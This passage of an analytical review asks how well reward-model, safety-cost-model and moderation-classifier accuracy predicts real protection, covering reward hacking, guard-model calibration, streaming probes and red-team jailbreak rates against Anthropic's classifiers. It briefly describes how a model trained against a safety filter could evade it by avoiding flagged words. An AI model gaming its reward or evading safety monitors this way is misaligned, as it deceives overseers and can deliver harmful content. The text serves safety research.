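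With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the negative correlations could be due to chance. They also depend on including a reward model built to be accurate but uninformative. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, when reward hacking can make the true reward start to fall. Reward models that were accurate on the standard data but not on the language model's own answers worked poorly for training, which supports the data view.

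Razin and colleagues also note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of several finished answers. A filter that ranks candidate actions does much the same thing, so a model can be ideal for a filter and still be a poor training signal.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that some errors even help training. A language model that often writes mediocre answers can get stuck on them, because they score above its current average. Giving those answers too low a score can push it towards better ones. Other errors, such as wrong scores for answers the model is very unlikely to write, have almost no effect. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, accuracy measures that account for these differences between errors usually predicted the trained model's performance better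 than those that don't, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The result about unlikely answers is less reassuring for safety. It guarantees that training with the wrong scores gives nearly the same probabilities as training with the right ones, but if the permitted difference is 1%, the probability of a catastrophic answer can still be up to one percentage point higher. The guarantee also applies only if the answer is extremely unlikely at first, and the maximum starting probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

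### Similar benchmark scores, different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain each choice before making it. One had accuracies of 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% on three benchmarks, and the other had 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. The researchers used each to train the same language model under the same conditions. Reward scores rose steadily in both runs, but one of the trained models kept improving on separate tests of its abilities while the other's performance collapsed.

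The two reward models differed in how often they made the right choice for the wrong reason. In one example, a reward model correctly chose a kind reply to someone whose presentation had gone badly, but gave the reply's bullet points as the reason. On the three benchmarks, the explanation didn't match a reference explanation for 37% to 62% of the worse teacher's correct choices, compared with 20% to 40% of the better teacher's.

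A single pair of reward models can't show that the faulty reasons caused the collapse. But Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to give the right reasons, and reported consistent gains in the language models trained with them. In their smaller, 8-billion-parameter version, training for the right reasons changed benchmark accuracy by less than one percentage point, so higher accuracy is unlikely to explain the gains. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them, so the measure may partly reflect similarity to Gemini's own reasoning.

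A safety cost model could fail in the same way. If it recognises dangerous instructions mainly by certain words, it can be accurate on ordinary text. A language model trained against it could then learn to avoid those words and still give the instructions.

A reward model's benchmark score gives some indication of how well a policy trained on it will perform. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by how well they predict individual users' preferences, and compared this ranking with the performance of the language models trained on them. The rank correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two existing benchmarks. When the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers, the correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for each of the other two. Someone who used even the best of these benchmarks to choose a reward model would often choose the wrong one. A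 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also describes the link between a reward model's accuracy and the trained policy's performance as poorly understood.

### A test for safety costs

None of these language-model experiments trained a policy against a separate safety cost model with a cost limit, so the results may not carry over. For example, if a cost model's scores are too close together, the algorithm can raise λ until the differences matter, but it has no such correction for a reward model. On the other hand, average quality can rise slightly even when a few responses are severely harmful, so a study of safety costs would have to count those harms separately.

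The robot studies do measure safety costs, but their critics keep learning while the policy changes. This makes it hard to tell whether a bad critic caused the violations or a bad policy gave the critic poor data. A cleaner test would freeze about 20 cost models that differ in held-out accuracy. Researchers would use each model to filter one fixed policy, and also to train a new policy with the same algorithm and cost limit each time.

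The task needs a true cost that a program can check, such as collisions in a simulator or forbidden file deletions by a language-model agent in a sealed test environment. At regular intervals, the researchers would count the true violations and measure each cost model's error on the original test data and on the actions that the current policy prefers. If the error grew on the preferred actions but stayed the same on the original data, this would show selection directly.

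Researchers should then repeat the training while updating each cost model with true labels for the policy's latest actions. If this prevented the violations, the main problem would be the missing data. If violations continued even though the models had become accurate on those actions, the cause would be the training signal or the algorithm. Each cost model gives only one trained policy to compare, so researchers would need about 20 cost models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6 between held-out accuracy and violations.

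## Does a moderation classifier's accuracy predict how much harm it stops?

A moderation classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how much harm it stops, because that also depends on how rare the harm is, how soon the filter acts and what happens after it does. Companies use these classifiers to screen social-media posts, requests to language models and the models' answers. These filters handle far more cases than any robot does, and a few companies publish measurements from live use.

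### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a service carries 10 million messages a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages, but it also flags 99,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same classifier would raise only 10 false alarms, and about 99% of its flags would be correct.

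A service that blocks messages automatically can't accept 100,000 false alarms a day, so it caps them by raising the threshold, which lowers recall. The table shows how far recall falls if the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow two bell curves of equal width. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful messages caught | Precision |
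|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 950 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 600 | 37% |
| 0.00034% | 34 | 298 | 90% |

The AUROC is about 0.998 in every row, because only the threshold changes. A developer who knows only the AUROC can't tell whether the filter will catch 95% of the harmful messages or 30%.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines the same measure for Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that in one quarter of 2025, the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This error rate is much lower because it counts mistakes as a share of all posts, and Meta removes only a small share of them. Neither figure measures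 recall, and a company could reach 91% precision by removing only the most blatant violations.

### Posts that people have already seen

A harmful post does most of its damage when people see it, so the harm a filter prevents depends on how early it removes posts as well as how many it catches. If a filter catches 95% of harmful posts after they have received 80% of the views they would otherwise get, it prevents 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%, of the exposure. A filter that catches half of them after 10% of those views prevents 45%.

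This calculation assumes that all posts are equally popular, but *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) found that public Facebook posts by news providers were not. Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025) reports that the data covered 2.6 million posts from 17,504 pages in the summer of 2023, and that the top 1% of posts in American English received 58% of all engagements (likes, shares and comments). If engagement with harmful posts is equally uneven, a classifier that misses only the most popular 1% of them has a recall of 99% but leaves more than half of their engagement untouched.

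Edelson and colleagues propose measuring how much engagement a removal prevents, which they call *prevented dissemination*. They trained a model to predict how much engagement each removed post would have received if it had stayed up, then compared that prediction with the engagement the post actually received. If a post was predicted to receive 1,000 engagements and had 750 when it was removed, the removal prevented 25% of them. Across the removed posts, removal prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement. Posts typically took three hours to collect half of their engagement, so removing a post the next day was too late to prevent much of it.

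Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found much the same in an earlier study, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, which examined posts by 2,551 US news sources around the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. In the weeks before the attack, posts that disappeared had been up for a median of 21 hours, and their removal prevented 21% of the predicted engagement. From January 12, Facebook also removed 1,416 mostly older posts. This prevented less than 1% of the predicted engagement, though a count of removals would make it look like a strong response.

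These percentages cover only part of Facebook's moderation. Goldstein and colleagues could not observe posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and blocking at that stage prevents all exposure. Their daily checks could also miss posts that disappeared within hours, and the researchers didn't know whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post. In the later study, most of the removed posts were spam. The measure also leaves out harmful posts that nobody removes, so a filter that instantly deleted one harmful post and missed 99 others would score 100%.

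### Measuring what users see

Platforms have their own measures that include violations a classifier misses. One is *prevalence*, which Facebook (2019) describes as the share of views that go to violating content. The company samples views instead of posts, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one. Prevalence also includes views of violations that a reviewer wrongly left up or that people saw before removal.

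Facebook used to emphasise its *proactive rate*, the share of removed posts that its systems found before any user reported them. For hate speech, this rose from 23.6% to over 97%. But Facebook (2021) acknowledges that the rate doesn't show how much its systems miss. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules, and Facebook removes 97 that its systems found and 3 that users reported. The proactive rate is 97%, although 900 of the posts are still up.

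YouTube's equivalent of prevalence is the *violative view rate*. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that reviewers judge the videos behind a sample of views, excluding spam. YouTube (2021) gave the rate as 0.16–0.18%, or 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. NZ Herald reported that the rate had been 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017, and that YouTube declined to give the banned videos' total views. YouTube credited the decline to its investment in people and machine learning. The rate alone can't confirm this, because YouTube also reduces recommendations of borderline videos, which could affect what people watch.

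Exposure measures can change even when the classifier stays the same. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in the violative view rate in 2025 to stricter rules on online gambling. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributed to world events.

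Meta is also a rare example of a large platform that raised its thresholds. In late 2024 it estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company then required more confidence before removing content, switched off some error-prone systems and relied more on user reports for less severe violations. Mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the increase in bullying to a spike in such posts in March, and the increase in violent and graphic content partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. Prevalence in most other areas hardly changed. Without a comparison group, nobody can determine how much additional exposure the higher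 thresholds caused.

### Finding rare harms in live traffic

Measuring prevalence takes a lot of labelling because most sampled views are harmless. If 1 view in 1,000 breaks the rules, reviewers who label 10,000 random views will find about ten violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), a study from the image-sharing site Pinterest, describes a system that uses a classifier to choose which views to label. It samples popular and risky content more heavily, then corrects for this so that the estimate stays unbiased. A language model labels the views, and researchers check its labels against a trusted set.

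The correction is simple if the classifier divides views into two groups. Suppose it marks 1% of views as risky, and these contain 80% of the violations. Reviewers label 5,000 views from each group and find about 400 violations in the risky group (8%) and one in the other (0.02%). The estimated prevalence is 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0.02%, or about 0.1%. A worse classifier would make this estimate less precise but would not bias it.

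Sampling the unflagged views is essential because the classifier would otherwise appear to catch every violation. The single violation found there accounts for a fifth of the total. Most of the uncertainty also comes from that group. For the same number of labels, the standard error in this example falls only from 0.032 to 0.020 percentage points.

Using a language model as the labeller makes larger samples affordable. But if a similar model also runs the filter, both may miss the same violations, which would make measured prevalence too low. Trusted human labels guard against this error.

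### Judging text while a model writes it

A language model produces its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and users often see each token as it appears. A filter can wait for the whole answer, which delays everything, or judge the text as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that judge the answer as the model writes it and stop the rest after one flag.

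A *probe* needs the least compute of these filters because it is a small classifier that reads internal activations the language model already computes. A single token can get a high score by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on the average score over 16 tokens. When the probe is in use, they replace this with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight.

Averaging token scores reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose harmless tokens score −4 and harmful ones +4, and the filter flags text when the average of the last 16 scores exceeds 0. One stray high score among harmless tokens raises the average only to −3.5, which does not trigger the filter. When harmful text begins, each token raises the average by 0.5, so it crosses the threshold at the ninth token. If the developer raises the threshold to 2 to avoid more false alarms, the filter flags the text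 at the thirteenth token, or after about ten words. That delay may matter little in a long set of instructions, but ten words could be the whole of a short command.

The training labels also cause a problem because they apply to whole conversations. If two conversations begin with the same harmless sentences and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most of the training weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most harmful. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without a penalty, but a confident false alarm still brings a large one. In their tests, weighting and averaging each reduced the number of harmful answers that got through, and combining them worked best.

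Detection rates often ignore how late a flag comes. In these tests, a flag at any point in the answer counted as a successful defence, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate the number of successful attacks. Suppose two classifiers each flag 95% of harmful answers, one after a tenth of the harmful text has appeared and the other after four fifths. The first keeps 85.5% of the harmful text from the user. The second keeps back only 19% because users have already seen most of the text by the time it is flagged, as happens when harmful posts are removed slowly.

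### From benchmarks to live traffic

Even a classifier that acts immediately can fail if live traffic differs from its test data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this for Google's language model in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, trained most of them on short prompts, and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows error rates for several probes and for two language models that classified the same prompts.

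| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
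| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe fails when other tokens dilute the harmful ones. If 100 harmful tokens each score +4 and all others score −1, the average is +1.5 in a 200-token prompt but almost exactly −1 when there are 900,000 other tokens. An *attention probe* gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but a very large number of irrelevant tokens can still outweigh a few harmful ones.

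Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is a compromise between limiting dilution and limiting false alarms.

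Kramár and colleagues found two remedies that work about equally well. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, as the data view predicts, but made training 22 times as expensive. Changing how the probe combines its scores cut the miss rate to 3.0% without any long training data. The lack of long prompts in the training data was therefore a problem, but a better design could largely make up for it.

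The validation set contained no long prompts either, so a developer who relied on it would have had no warning. A threshold set by conformal calibration on short prompts would have the same weakness.

An overall score can hide such a failure even when the test set includes it. Kramár and colleagues combine all the error rates into one number, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. This weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but here it favours the plain attention probe, which has an error of 3.5% despite missing nearly nine in ten long attacks. Another version missed none of the long attacks but flagged 6.5% of the harmless long prompts, and its error is 4.5%.

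Familiar test prompts can also inflate accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested *guard models*, language models trained to classify harm, on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. All the models did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. The new prompts were only a tenth of the total, so this drop lowered its overall accuracy by less than 6 points. The paper suggests that the model had overfitted to the public benchmarks, but the new prompts were also less explicit, so part of the gap may come from their difficulty.

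A guard model's performance also depends on the subject matter. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models across eight domains, such as social media, and found that models tended to do well in some and poorly in others. The recall of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail ranged from 27% to 80%, depending on the content. A company could not judge from a single average how well a filter works on its own traffic.

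A classifier's scores overstate the probability of harm when harmful messages are rarer in real traffic than in the test set. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are harmful, so that 99% of those scoring 0.99 are harmful. In traffic where 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, the odds that a message with that score is harmful are 9,999 times lower, so only about 1% of such messages are harmful. A message would need a score of about 0.99999 to have a 90% chance of being harmful.

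Guard models are not well calibrated even on benchmarks. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. Their reliability also varied with the language model whose answers they judged. *Temperature scaling*, which divides all the raw scores by one constant, improved calibration. Scaling makes a threshold easier to interpret but doesn't change the order of the scores, so with the same limit on false alarms, the filter catches as much harm as before.

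Measured performance falls further when people adapt to a filter, much as a cost model's errors grow when a policy trains against it.

### Refusals, cost and protection together

Anthropic's classifiers are among the few deployed systems with published figures for refusals, compute and protection. They are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

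Cunningham and colleagues compare four later systems. The first has separate classifiers for requests and answers. The second uses one classifier that reads each answer together with the request. The third adds a classifier that uses less compute and selects which exchanges the larger one checks. The fourth, the production system, uses a probe for this first check and, when the probe flags an exchange, combines its score with the larger classifier's.

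Paid testers measured each system's protection by looking for ways around it. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an approach that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
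| Request and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Using two stages helps with the base-rate problem because a false alarm in the first stage leads only to a second check. In the example with 10 million messages, suppose two classifiers each have 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. If the service blocks only messages that both flag, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and catches 90% of the harmful messages. A single classifier with the same number of false alarms caught 60%. Real classifiers make many of the same errors, so the gain is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which makes the probe useful to combine with an external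 classifier. In the production system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

The gain in protection is less certain than the large fall in cost. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the first system. The 95% confidence interval for the production system runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the first system's rate. The forbidden questions and the payments also changed between tests. Still, in about 1,700 hours, nobody found an approach that got the production system to answer all eight questions in even half the usual detail.

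The refusal rate comes from a *shadow deployment* in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without blocking anything. The 0.05% rate counts both correct and mistaken refusals. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at least four of every five refusals would be mistakes, even if the system caught every harmful exchange. The low rate means that the system rarely disturbs users, but it doesn't measure how much harm the system prevents.

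### Refusal and recovery for agents

Refusal can be a dangerous fallback for an *agent* (a language model that takes a series of actions), as with the car heading for an obstacle. Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a guardrail called ReGuard on the outcomes of whole action sequences, so that it provides both the monitor and the fallback.

Pandya and colleagues used ReGuard to protect three language models of different sizes in a driving simulation. With all three, it led to more safe arrivals than the Llama Guard-style monitor, although its detection was far from perfect. It recognised 99% of the actions from which its recovery policy could keep the car safe, but only 56% of those from which it couldn't. The researchers explain that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. GPT-5, prompted to act as a guardrail with minimal reasoning, recognised 92% of the unsafe actions but only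 2% of the safe ones. When each guardrail drove the whole way, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and GPT-5 in 39.5%.

A second test involved online shopping. The agent started with a cart that was over budget and could remove up to five items to bring the total below $50 before checkout. Refusing to act would leave the cart over budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small Llama model that ReGuard was built on succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to establish a difference between the models, but GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable general model may already be able to recover in familiar tasks.

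Even a guardrail that is given the right action prevents little harm if the person ignores its advice. In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so the test measured only whether its advice changed what the driver did. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with a driver who acted only on advice that seemed urgent.

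These results support using recovery where a simulator can show which actions lead to harm. Pandya and colleagues note that many agent tasks have no such simulator, and ReGuard learned only one fixed definition of safety for each task. An agent that handles email or files may have no tested recovery policy, in which case stopping to ask the user may be the better fallback.

### What a live experiment can measure

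A benchmark gives each item a fixed label, so it can't show how removing an item changes what people do next. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* measured this effect in 412 million Facebook comments. It used a *fuzzy regression discontinuity design*, which compares comments whose scores fall just above and just below a threshold for action. These comments are nearly alike, but those above the threshold are more likely to be removed.

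For example, suppose Facebook deletes 80% of the comments just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, and rule-breaking later occurs in 9% of the first group's threads and 12% of the second's. The deletion rates differ by 60 percentage points and the rule-breaking rates by 3, so each deletion lowers the chance of later rule-breaking by 3/0.6, or 5 percentage points. In the actual study, deletions reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even among other participants. A count of correctly classified comments would leave out this benefit. But the method applies only to comments near the threshold, and the most harmful ones score far above it.

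A platform could measure a new filter's effects by randomly assigning some communities to it and others to the existing filter, then comparing views of violating content, mistaken removals and later behaviour. Randomising individual posts would work less well, because removing one post can affect the replies to others. Staff could also review a random sample of blocked items to estimate how many were harmless, since the log doesn't show what would have happened if they hadn't been blocked.

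Such an experiment needs about 1.5 million independently sampled and labeled views in each group to detect a fall in prevalence from 0.10% to 0.09% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Views within one community resemble each other, which raises this number, but sampling risky views more heavily lowers it.

If a platform can't acceptably leave a comparison group on the old filter for long, it can introduce the new filter to communities in stages, in a random order. Every community eventually gets the new filter, and the platform can estimate its effect by comparing communities that have it with those still waiting. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a phased introduction of AI systems and attributes an 80% reduction in user reports of high-profile impersonation to one of them. User reports are closer to the harm than a benchmark score is, but they can also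 fall because fewer impersonators are active or users report less. If the order were random, such a trend would also appear in the communities still waiting.

Developers of language-model agents could keep the classifier and its threshold fixed and randomise only whether the agent responds to a flag by refusing, asking the user to confirm, or switching to a safer action. They would count completed tasks and harmful outcomes, first in a sealed test environment and then in real use, but only where mistakes are reversible. Because detection is identical in all three groups, any systematic difference in harm must come from the response.
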